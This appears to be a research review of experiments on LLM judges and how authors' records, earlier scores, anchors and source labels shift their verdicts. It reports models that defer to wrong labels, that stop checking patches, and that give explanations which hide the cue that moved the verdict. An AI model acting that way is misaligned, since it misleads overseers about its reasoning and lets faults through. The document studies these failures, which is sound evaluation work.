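A base rate that comes only from a model's general knowledge may change from one conversation to the next. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film's rating passing different thresholds. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers contradicted one another in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and type of test. When they asked the questions within a single conversation, contradictions fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in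 30 for Gemma-4-31B. A reviewing agent that has to supply its own fault rate, and that opens a new conversation for each patch, could therefore start from a different rate each time.

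## How experiments tell checking from reliance on history

A single approval does not show whether a judge read the patch or only looked up its author. An experimenter can tell the difference over many patches by varying the author's track record and the patch separately.

### Crossing the record with the case

Suppose an experimenter has 100 faulty patches and 100 sound ones. The judge reviews every patch twice, in separate conversations. One conversation includes a note that 190 of the author's 200 earlier patches were sound, and the other a note that only 60 were. Nothing else changes. This *two-by-two design* crosses two records (good or poor) with two kinds of case (sound or faulty). The table gives the share of patches that each of three imaginary judges would flag.

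| Judge | Good record, faulty patch | Good record, sound patch | Poor record, faulty patch | Poor record, sound patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the patch | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Uses only the record | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Uses both | 66% | 10% | 90% | 34% |

An experiment with only faulty patches would show that a good record makes the third judge miss more faults, but not that it also makes the judge raise fewer false alarms.

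Language models suit this design because they start each conversation afresh, so the same model can review every version. A person would recognise the patch the second time. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) crossed source labels with the presence or absence of a logical fallacy in news comments, and assigned each human participant to a single label.

The experimenter also needs verdicts made without any record, to tell whether the good record lowered the flag rate or the poor one raised it. A comparison with a neutral sentence about as long as the record is useful too, because any extra text can change a verdict. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, and found that even an explanation with no specific content made the models slightly more likely to reject an answer.

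### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, divides a verdict into two parts. The judge forms an impression of how suspicious a patch is, and then flags the patch if the impression is strong enough. Faulty patches seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. *Discrimination* is how far apart the groups are, and the *threshold* is how suspicious a patch must seem before the judge flags it. The usual measures are

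d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of faulty patches that the judge flags, and F is the share of sound patches that it flags. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. A d′ of 0 means that the judge flags faulty and sound patches equally often. The threshold, c, is higher for a judge that is more reluctant to flag. (Some studies count acceptances instead of objections, which reverses the sign of c.)

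Now take two judges that perform identically without a record, and tell both that the author's record is good.

| | Faulty patches flagged | Sound patches flagged | d′ | c | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either judge, no record | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| Judge A, good record | 66% | 10% | 1.69 | 0.43 | 78% |
| Judge B, good record | 25% | 10% | 0.61 | 0.98 | 57.5% |

Judge A tells faulty patches from sound ones as well as before, but now needs stronger evidence to call a patch faulty. Correct use of the record can have this effect, because a fault that is less probable to begin with takes stronger evidence to establish. However, Judge A now misses 34 faults in 100 instead of 20, and overall accuracy hardly changes because the judge also raises fewer false alarms. Cai and colleagues likewise found that adding a plausible explanation to each answer lowered real judges'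 overall accuracy by less than two percentage points, but lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected by about 13 points.

A higher threshold alone does not explain Judge B's results. If Judge B had only raised its threshold until it caught 25% of the faults, it would have flagged about 1% of the sound patches, but it flagged 10%. Its flags now depend much less on whether the patch is faulty, which suggests that it has stopped checking the patches.

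A reviewer may have stopped checking some patches but not others. The reviewer described earlier normally catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound patches, but these rates drop to 45% and 5% when a trusted name is attached. Someone who read every second patch properly and approved the rest unread would produce the same rates. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 9 in both conditions, so it doesn't reveal the problem, but d′ falls from 2.56 to 1.52. A low d′ doesn't distinguish skipped patches from careless reading. If the reviewer is an agent, a log of the files it opened can help tell them apart. Smyth and colleagues used such logs to find unread files.

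With 100 patches of each kind, a d′ near 1.7 is uncertain by about ±0.4, so the experiment would detect Judge B's decline but could easily miss a small one. If a judge flags every faulty patch, z(H) is infinite. A common fix is to add half a flag to each count and one patch to each total. The formulas also assume that impressions of faulty and sound patches are equally spread out. If they are not, moving the threshold alone can change d′. Checking whether the spreads are equal requires graded ratings. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) used a version of the theory that allows for unequal spreads.

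In published experiments, the wording around a case often changes a model's threshold more than its ability to tell cases apart. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same harmful and harmless requests under different instructions. The instructions mainly changed how readily the models refused, and had smaller and less consistent effects on how well they distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Cai and colleagues likewise found a clear average shift in threshold but no clear change in d′, a measure of discrimination.

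Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, came closest to the imaginary experiment. They told eight models that the same code came from an author of high or low standing, and tested both vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. When the author's standing changed how often a model flagged vulnerable code, it usually changed how often the model flagged repaired code by a similar amount. But only about half of the flagged functions were vulnerable, the same as if the models had flagged at random from equal numbers of each. Because the models could barely tell vulnerable code from repaired code, the result is weak evidence that an author's good reputation doesn't make models check less carefully.

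### Four further controls

A note about a patch makes a claim and also draws the judge's attention to a particular line, so comparing a false note with no note mixes the two effects. Suppose a patch copies a user's name into a fixed amount of memory without checking its length. The judge reads either a true note that nothing checks the length before line 40 or a false note that line 38 checks it. Both notes point to the same operation, so a difference in verdicts comes from what they claim. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) bases its test of security audits on such pairs.

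Accuracy is a poor measure of the result, because a judge that already flags almost everything has little room to flag more. Liu and Gao measure how much further a false note moves verdicts towards what the note claims than a true note does. Suppose a judge passes 20% of faulty patches after a true note and 45% after a false reassurance, a shift of 25 points. Suppose it also flags 20% of sound patches after a true note and 25% after a false alarm, a shift of 5 points. This judge accepts reassurance more readily than warnings. A general reluctance to flag would not fully explain this pattern, because false alarms also made the judge flag slightly more.

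A second control is to score the reason as well as the verdict. The judge might flag the patch because a variable has a confusing name, without detecting the missing length check. If it flags 80 of 100 faulty patches but identifies the real fault in only 50, the other 30 flags are not evidence that it found the fault. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had judges choose from a fixed list of reasons and counted a fault as caught only if the reason was right. Such a list needs an option for everything the judge might reasonably detect, or a judge that identified the fault will be scored as having missed it.

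The experimenter should also compare the judge with a plain lookup in the record. Suppose 50 of a trusted contributor's next 1,000 patches are faulty. A lookup that approves everything from that contributor is 95% accurate but catches none of the faults. A judge that catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 20% of sound patches finds 40 of the 50, but it also flags 190 sound patches, so it is only 80% accurate. The experimenter should therefore compare the two on the cases that the record gets wrong. If the judge flags those cases more often than it flags sound patches, it must be examining the cases themselves. Shah and colleagues created such cases by deleting entries from a register of replaced documents.

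The last control is to check whether the judge's explanations mention the author's history. Suppose the experimenter swaps the good and poor records on 100 patches and the verdict changes on 20. Some verdicts would have changed even with the same prompt, so the experimenter should also repeat the original prompts. If the explanations mention the author's history for only one of the 20, a manager who reads them to find undue influence will miss the other 19. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) measures both how often verdicts change (the verdict shift rate) and how often explanations mention the cue (the cue acknowledgement rate).

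Counting changes patch by patch also shows changes that cancel out in the average. If 11 verdicts change from "flag" to "pass" and 9 change the other way, the total number of flags falls by only two. The explanations are weaker evidence than the verdicts, because a judge can mention a record that made no difference, and a judge that omits the record is not necessarily concealing it.

### When following the record is right

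The main objection to these experiments is that a model may be right to follow a record it believes to be genuine. In the two-by-two design, half of the patches are faulty whichever record the judge sees, so the record is useless. The experimenter knows that, but the judge has been told that 95% of the author's patches are sound.

How far should the judge's threshold move? Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, explain that the best threshold depends on the base rate, on the costs and benefits of each outcome, and on how much the two groups overlap. For a fault rate p, it is

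best c = ln[ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed fault) ] / d′

If a missed fault and a false alarm are equally bad, Judge A's threshold of 0.43 is right for a fault rate of about 32%. For a rate of 5%, the best threshold is 1.75, at which the judge would catch only 18% of faults and flag 0.5% of sound patches, so Judge A gave the record too little weight. But if a missed fault is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at that 5% rate is 0, and Judge A should not have moved its threshold. A fall in the number of faults caught therefore does not by itself show an error.

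The same problem arises when a model changes a correct answer because a source disagrees. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, told models that a source with a stated accuracy had chosen a particular answer to a multiple-choice question. That answer was always wrong, so every switch to it counted as a failure. But Ravikiran and Vohra say their results do not establish over-deference, because a claim of 90% reliability is potential evidence from the model's point of view.

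A reliable source can justify switching from an answer the model thinks is probably right. Suppose a question has ten options, and the model gives its own answer a 60% chance and each of the others about 4.4%. A source that is right 90% of the time picks one of the others. If the source's mistakes are spread evenly, it is 81 times as likely to pick that option when the option is correct as when the model's answer is correct. This raises the odds of the source's option against the model's from 4.4:60 to about 6:1, so the model should switch. Under these assumptions, it should keep its own answer only if it is more than 90% confident. With a source that is right 20% of the time, the threshold falls to 20%.

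Among questions they had first answered correctly, Gemma-4-31B switched to the wrong option 1.3% of the time when the source's stated reliability was 20% and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%. Qwen3-32B switched 27.3% and 25.9% of the time. Gemma switched far more often than Qwen for the 90% source, but Qwen's behaviour is harder to defend because it treated a poor source and a good one almost alike.

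In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. An experimenter therefore has to know how reliable the record is, what the model was told about it, and whether the model could have checked the case before calling the change an error.

Reliability determines how large the shift should be, which is easier to test when the judge gives probabilities. Suppose that, starting from even odds, the judge gives a patch an 80% chance of being faulty, or odds of 4 to 1. If the true fault rate is 5%, the odds should become 4 to 19, or a 17% chance. A judge that answers 5% whatever the patch contains is only repeating the record. *BASIL* (2025) applies a similar Bayesian standard to separate rational changes of belief from sycophancy, the habit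 of agreeing with the user. Shapira and colleagues point out that the model's initial confidence and the source's reliability are usually unknown outside such controlled tests.

The overall amount of reliance can be right even if it occurs in the wrong cases. For example, a reviewer could approve as many patches as an ideal reviewer would, but approve the wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which concerns people who receive advice from AI, distinguishes between the loss caused by following advice too often or too rarely and the loss caused by failing to tell situations apart.

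Whether a model judging code should use the author's track record depends on the question it was asked. If the prompt asks for the overall probability of a fault, the model should use the record. If the prompt asks what the code shows, or tells the model to disregard the author, then changing its verdict because of the record breaks the instruction, even when Bayes' rule would support the change. Forensic scientists face a similar conflict, known as the criminalist's paradox. An analyst who knows the other evidence in a case may reach the right conclusion more often, but that conclusion is less useful to a court that will weigh the other evidence itself.

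A judge that cannot examine the case has little to go on except the record. When a judge is asked to review code and the fault is visible in the prompt, relying on the author's name is much harder to justify. The more accurately a judge can check the case, the less the author's record should affect its verdict.

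## Earlier scores and estimates that pull a new judgement

An earlier verdict on a piece of work is a very small track record. When a writer resubmits a text, or one model rechecks another's labels, the prompt often contains the first verdict. The new judge may treat that verdict as evidence, but even an irrelevant number can pull a judgement towards it.

### Random numbers and genuine verdicts

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman showed that an irrelevant number can pull an estimate toward it. Participants saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median answer was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. Psychologists call this effect *anchoring* and the number an *anchor*. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. Fritz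 Strack and Thomas Mussweiler later proposed that the anchor brings to mind facts consistent with it.

A common measure of the effect is the anchoring index:

index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is 20/55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means answers moved as far as the anchors did.

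The number on the wheel is equally probable whatever the true answer is (its likelihood ratio is 1), so any movement towards it is a mistake. An earlier score from a real judge is evidence about the essay's quality. Suppose a judge would give an essay 4.2 out of 5, then learns that an equally reliable judge gave it 2.0. If their errors are independent, the best estimate is roughly the midpoint, 3.1. If the earlier score had been 3.9, the midpoint would be 4.05, so the new score should hardly move. The earlier score should also count for less if the writer has since revised the essay.

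Even a justified shift leads to double counting if an editor later averages the 2.0 and the 3.1 as though they were independent.

### Judges that see an earlier score

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured how far an earlier score shifts an LLM judge's own score. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 texts, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. The texts were meant to be competent but not exceptional, and they stayed the same throughout. Judges scored them from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as acceptance.

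The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the judge saw the task, the answer and the scoring guide. In the second, the researchers also told the judge that the answer was a revision. In the third, they added an attempt number and a prior score. They drew that score at random between 0 and 3.99 and did not tell the judge it was random. They kept it below 4 to imitate a workflow in which accepted answers never come back for another review.

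Eight models judged every text 100 times in each condition at each of four temperatures (settings for how random a model's output is). That made 192,000 attempts, of which 185,271 produced a valid score. The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptances (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
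| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to 0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to 0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.04 | +4.2 |

The intervals reflect differences between the 20 texts, because thousands of calls on one text provide little information about others. Claude's interval is wide because its shift varied a lot from text to text. The last two changes in acceptances are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A small shift can still matter if many scores lie near the cut-off. Gemma's acceptances fell by nearly six points although its average score hardly moved.

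Scores fell by only 0.05 points on average for code review, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three types of text. This might be because code gives a judge more to check, but the study did not test the reason.

Scores also fell for texts that had room to rise. Kapetanovic and colleagues found 60 combinations of judge and text that averaged between 3.0 and 4.5 in the first condition. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points. This range excludes texts that scored close to 5 in the first condition, which had little room to move except downwards and so could have produced a fall by themselves.

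Every prior score in the experiment was a failing one, so the results don't show whether a high score would raise the next verdict. All the texts were fairly good, so the results also don't show whether the failing scores made the judges stricter or made them worse at telling good texts from bad. The judges had reason to think the scores were genuine, so a shift in their verdicts was not necessarily an error. The researchers tried a warning and step-by-step reasoning on one text, and neither reduced the shift.

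### A wrong label on real data

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested labels on real data from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with its rules. People had sorted 441 samples into compliant, drifting and prohibited. An older classifier, built on Llama-3-8B, had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly.

GPT-4.1 rechecked the 222 cases that the classifier had mislabelled. It corrected 21.6% of them when the prompt gave no history and 23.0% when the prompt mentioned a revision, but only 11.3% when the prompt showed the classifier's wrong label. GPT-4.1 repeated that label in 82% of cases when the prompt showed it, compared with 66% when the prompt did not.

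The researchers attached a false label to each of the 219 samples that the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these samples fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It had judged 167 of them correctly without a label, and it changed its answer to the false label on 17 of those, or about 10%.

These results show that GPT-4.1 was no longer judging independently, but not that displaying earlier labels would make the whole system less accurate. When GPT-4.1 saw the wrong labels, it corrected 23 fewer of them. In normal use, it would also see the correct labels on the other 219 samples, which might prevent some of the 52 mistakes it made there. Preventing 23 of those mistakes would leave total accuracy unchanged.

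GPT-4.1 was also a weak checker. Without seeing any labels, it classified 215 of the 441 samples correctly, slightly fewer than the old classifier. It agreed with 76% of the classifier's right labels and 66% of its wrong ones. Its agreement was therefore only weak evidence that a label was right (a likelihood ratio of about 1.16), even though hiding the labels kept its judgement independent.

### Whether the size of the score matters

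Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how an earlier score affects GPT-4.1's judgement of one creative-writing text, and the presence of a score seemed to matter much more than its size. They used the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible first digit of its own score. With no history in the prompt, it gave a 5 a probability of 93% and a 4 a probability of 7%. With a prior score in the prompt, the probability of a 4 rose to almost 100%, whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. A judge that treats an earlier score as evidence should react more strongly to a 1.0 than to a 3.9.

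This pattern is hard to defend as a use of evidence, but the finding is narrow. The researchers chose this text because the effect was strong there. The first digit of a score also doesn't show changes after the decimal point. When they repeated the test on three Llama models, the smallest showed a weaker version of the pattern. The other two barely reacted to the prior score, so their results can't be used to tell whether its size matters.

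On a text about relativity, GPT-4.1 itself came much closer to using an earlier opinion as a judge should. Each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by 0.27. If the relationship was linear, a prior score of 1.0 lowered the new score by about 0.8 points, and a prior score of 3.9 lowered it by only about 0.05.

It is also unclear whether the score caused the shift. The third condition added an attempt number and rearranged the information around it, and no version of the prompt put an irrelevant number in the same place.

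### Earlier estimates of a patient's risk

A model that repeatedly assesses a patient may receive its own previous estimate each time. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, studied this using the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed invasive ventilation. Qwen3-8B estimated, at up to four points in a patient's first day, the risk that the patient would need ventilation within the next 24 hours.

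When the prompt included the previous estimate, the new one was 9.5 percentage points higher on average than when the model saw only the patient's current data. It was further from the actual outcome in 46% of cases and closer in 30%. But the model's previous estimate and the patient's condition change together, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing the previous estimate.

Zeng and Zhang therefore held the patient's data fixed and replaced the previous estimate with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Raising the previous estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26.2 points on average. This is about a third of the 80-point change, similar to the wheel of fortune's effect on people. They repeated the experiment with a different group of patients and a different outcome, the need for drugs that raise blood pressure, and found a shift of 24.5 points.

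A misleading figure made the estimates very inaccurate. Each estimate's error was its distance from the outcome, with ventilation counted as 1 and no ventilation as 0. The average error was 0.326 when the supplied figure favoured the actual outcome, such as 90% for a patient who did need ventilation. It was 0.588 when the figure favoured the opposite outcome, which is worse than answering 50% for everyone. The gap of 0.262 is the same result as the 26-point shift, because the two must be equal when outcomes are 0 or 1.

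A doctor with little evidence might reasonably rely on an earlier assessment by a colleague who knew the patient well. Here, the supplied figure was meant to represent the model's own earlier estimate, which deserved much less weight because the model's predictions were barely better than chance. Given one patient who would soon need ventilation and one who would not, it gave the first a higher risk only about 55% of the time.

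The model still responded to the patient's condition. With the previous estimate fixed, much worse breathing measurements raised its estimate by 45 points, and much better ones lowered it by 26. A low estimate has little room to fall, which explains some of this difference, but some remained after Zeng and Zhang allowed for that. An estimate that is too high may therefore take longer to correct than one that is too low.

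### Whether larger and reasoning models resist anchors

The evidence on model size conflicts. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 100 questions. For 60 of them, the model first said whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given figure, and then estimated the quantity. The other 40 questions each followed an irrelevant number. For example, a model might read that a slot machine had stopped on 114 and then estimate the weight of a pelican.

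The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, showed a clear effect on 61% of the questions. GPT-4o showed one on 27%, and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, on 25% and 22%. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models resist anchors better and that reasoning helps. The difference between small and large models is substantial, but the gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning models is only a few questions. On the questions that used irrelevant numbers as anchors, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o. The test for those questions counted any large enough change in either direction, so some answers may have moved away from the anchor.

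Other studies did not find this pattern. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 shifted the most of all the judges, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama shifted less than both the smaller and the larger Llama. Zeng and Zhang found that a previous estimate increased the average error of all eight models they tested. They also measured how often the estimate did harm rather than good, and on this measure the larger model did better in the Qwen and Mistral families but worse in the MedGemma family.

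Lou (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that the stronger GPT models of the time were still susceptible to anchoring. However, the prompt told the model to make an educated guess "based on the provided information", and its only caution was that the hints might not be relevant, so a model that used a hint was partly following instructions.

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, tested reasoning in simulated price negotiations. They told the seller to open above its target price and measured how much worse the buyer's deal became. They scored the buyer 1 for getting its target price and 0 for paying the highest price it should accept.

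| Buyer | Loss when unaware of the tactic | Loss when told of the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, resisted the tactic better than Qwen2.5 in both cases. The reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o only when it had been told about the tactic. A seller who opens high may also bargain harder, so anchoring may not account for all of the loss.

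A model's size and reasoning may affect anchoring less than its confidence in its answer. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) describe earlier work by two of them which found that models with low confidence were susceptible to anchoring even when they were accurate, while confidently wrong models could resist it. A model's resistance therefore doesn't show that its answer is right.

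Confidence also makes newer models harder to test for anchoring. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used many of Huang and colleagues' questions on more recent systems. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash already knew too many of the answers for Jhang to run the planned anchoring tests on them. A model that knows the answer doesn't need an anchor, so its resistance is weak evidence of how it would judge an unfamiliar essay or patch.

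### Whether a reliable source pulls harder

Jhang's experiment also varied the stated source of a number. Each question came with a figure that was the true answer either multiplied or divided by 1.5. The prompt attributed the same figure either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable reference source. A model that doesn't know the answer should ignore the figure when it is described as random and move its estimate towards it when it is attributed to the reference source.

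The models did not respond consistently to the source of a number. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly moved towards random numbers. On a logarithmic version of the anchoring index, gpt-oss-120b scored only 0.04 for random numbers, but Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, scored 0.95. Qwen3-8B followed random numbers almost completely, so a reliable source could hardly have increased the effect.

Even these scores depended on the format of the answer. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's index for random numbers fell to 0.34, while gpt-oss-120b's rose to 0.20. The results for Sol and Sonnet suggest that some current models largely ignore numbers the prompt describes as random, but these results don't show how those models would treat a real earlier score.

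### Where in the network anchoring arises

Researchers have tried to trace anchoring to parts of the prompt and to parts of the network. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) looked for its source in parts of the prompt, using six small, older models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. For questions like the one in the wheel experiment, he calculated the probability each model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%. A higher anchor usually raised the average answer, typically by about 7 percentage points.

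He then measured how much the anchor contributed to the probability of each answer. The prompt had four parts: a scene, a comparison question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor. With S standing for any combination of the other three parts, the anchor's contribution to one answer, called its Banzhaf value, is

β = ⅛ Σ [log P(answer | S and anchor) − log P(answer | S)]

The sum covers all eight combinations. Valencia-Clavijo averaged β over the 101 answers and compared the high anchor with the low one. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor often raised the estimate but contributed less on average.

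These results are compatible because they measure different things. If a high anchor makes every answer less probable, but low answers most of all, the average estimate rises while the average contribution falls. The method shows how text in the prompt affects the output, and Valencia-Clavijo does not claim that it identifies an internal mechanism.

Huang and colleagues studied the internal values of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using *activation patching*. In this method, researchers run a model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, then repeat the corrupted run with some internal values copied from the normal run. If this restores the original answer, the copied values carry information that the answer depends on. Researchers can locate that information by repeating the test at each word and layer.

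On ten questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the layers before the middle of the network. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is a shallow effect. The result shows where the model reads the anchor more clearly than where the anchor alters the judgement, because once later words carry information about the anchor, changing the values at the anchor's own position may no longer make a difference.

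Owusu and colleagues traced the connections between components instead. They gave four models, the basic and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, 100 questions with nine possible answers each. A sentence about a slot machine supplied the anchor, and a control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same length. They measured

m = score of the correct answer − score of the answer that matches the anchor

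where the scores are the model's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. The anchor lowered m in all four models.

To find the connections responsible, the researchers ranked them by their estimated effect on m, kept the top-ranked ones as they were under the control prompt, and set everything else to its state under the anchored prompt. If m returns to its control value, the chosen connections account for the effect. Averaged over selections of different sizes, connections recovered more than 91% of the change in m, compared with 60% to 71% when the researchers selected whole components by the same method. The effect therefore seems to depend on how information passes between components rather than on a few biased components.

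About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for high and low anchors, and connections chosen for one direction worked almost as well for the other. Instruction tuning changed which connections mattered most. With low anchors, Qwen2.5-7B's own top 5% recovered 92% of the change in that model, while the top 5% from its instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%. A repair designed for one version of a model may therefore fail on the next.

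The location of the important connections also varied between model families. They were mostly in the early layers of the Llama models, which fits Huang and colleagues' result, but in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models. The early location may therefore be specific to Llama.

All three studies used models with at most about 8 billion parameters and tested numbers that were not evidence about the answer. None examined a model's internals as it processed a genuine earlier verdict on the work it was judging. They therefore don't show whether such a verdict acts through the same connections as a slot-machine number, or whether the model uses the verdict as evidence or simply shifts its own judgement towards it.

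## Credentials, reputation and past dealings with a source

An earlier score at least concerns the work under review, but often a judge knows only something about the source, such as a job title, a university, a few past answers or a reputation score. The label "expert" is the least informative of these because it places the author in a group without giving that group's error rate, so a judge that relies on it has to supply the rate itself.

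### Labels on unchanged work

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash pairs of responses with invented source labels and asked which response in each pair was better. They used 100 pairs of explanations from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. A sentence after the responses attributed each one to a human, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the two labels and asked again.

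When the first explanation was labeled "expert" and the second "unknown", GPT-4o chose the first in 62 of 100 pairs. With the labels swapped, it chose the first in 44. The difference, 18 percentage points, is the verdict shift rate, and it means that at least 18 verdicts changed. With "human" in place of "expert", the shift was 7 points. Both models favored work labeled as human over work labeled as a language model's, and favored both over work from an unknown source. Neither model mentioned a label when explaining its verdicts.

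In 2026, Marioriyad and colleagues extended the experiment to six judges and more kinds of label. They used the same two collections and reported mostly the same figures for GPT-4o, so the second study does not independently confirm the first. The table gives the results for short stories, with shifts in percentage points.

| Judge | Shift towards "human" over "language model" | Explanations that mention it | Shift towards "educated" over "uneducated" | Explanations that mention it |
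|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Labels giving the author's gender moved verdicts by −6 to +4 points, in no consistent direction, which shows roughly how much the rate varies by chance. By that standard, most of the shifts in the table are too large to be chance. On the explanations, however, the human label's advantage with GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen and Llama was only 6 or 7 points, which is close to chance variation.

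Averaged over every kind of label, the shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for explanations, possibly because a factual answer gives a judge more to check. The date label had the opposite pattern in GPT-4o, which preferred work dated 2025 to work dated 1950 by 30 points for explanations and 16 for stories. That makes some sense, because facts go out of date.

The judges' explanations did not reliably show what had influenced their verdicts. When judging the Reddit explanations, Gemma mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of its reasons and Qwen in 46%, although swapping the ethnicity labels moved their verdicts by 0 and 3 points. On the stories, Claude mentioned education in 1.5% of its reasons, although education moved its verdicts by 65 points.

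A shift of 65 or 74 points is hard to defend when the whole story is in the prompt. But neither study reports whether the labels made judges choose the worse response more often, so the results show that labels influence verdicts but not how much they reduce accuracy. All of the judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The stated source of an opinion can also change how a model responds to it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral assess 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics. They varied whether the prompt attributed a statement to another language model or to a person of a given nationality, and collected 192,000 assessments. Without a source, the four models largely agreed with one another. When the prompt attributed a statement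 to a Chinese person, all four agreed with the statement less, and the drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese company's model.

Nationality is a much worse guide than expertise to whether a statement is true. But many of the statements were matters of opinion, so a model could agree or disagree with them without making a factual error. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models react to a source than that they stop checking facts.

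### Prestige in peer review

Peer review is a more practical test, because reviewers often know an author's institution and have plenty to check in the manuscript. Human reviewers who can see the names sometimes favour famous authors and top universities, although *Need or Reputation?* (2026) notes that the size of this effect varies between fields. Language models may have learned the same habit. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier simulation of peer review in which the authors' institution was the main source of bias and manuscripts from low-prestige institutions faced a clear penalty.

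Two studies from 2026 reached opposite results. *When AI reviews science* (2026) gave models identical papers and added a sentence to the instructions saying the paper came from either a "world-leading lab" or a "lesser-known institution". Averaged over two models, the first description raised scores by 0.25 points and the second lowered them by 0.72.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found no effect of author prestige on manuscript scores. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large scored manuscripts whose authors were hidden, high-prestige or low-prestige. Qwen's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 respectively, and Pixtral's were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08.

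This second study also tested whether the models still looked for mistakes. Some of the manuscripts contained errors, and the odds that a model detected them were 1.09 times as high with prestigious authors as with hidden ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Even a real difference of that size would only raise a detection rate of 50% to 52%, and it would mean the models found slightly more errors when the authors were prestigious. Error detection is better evidence about checking than the scores are, since a reviewer can score a famous lab generously and still find every error.

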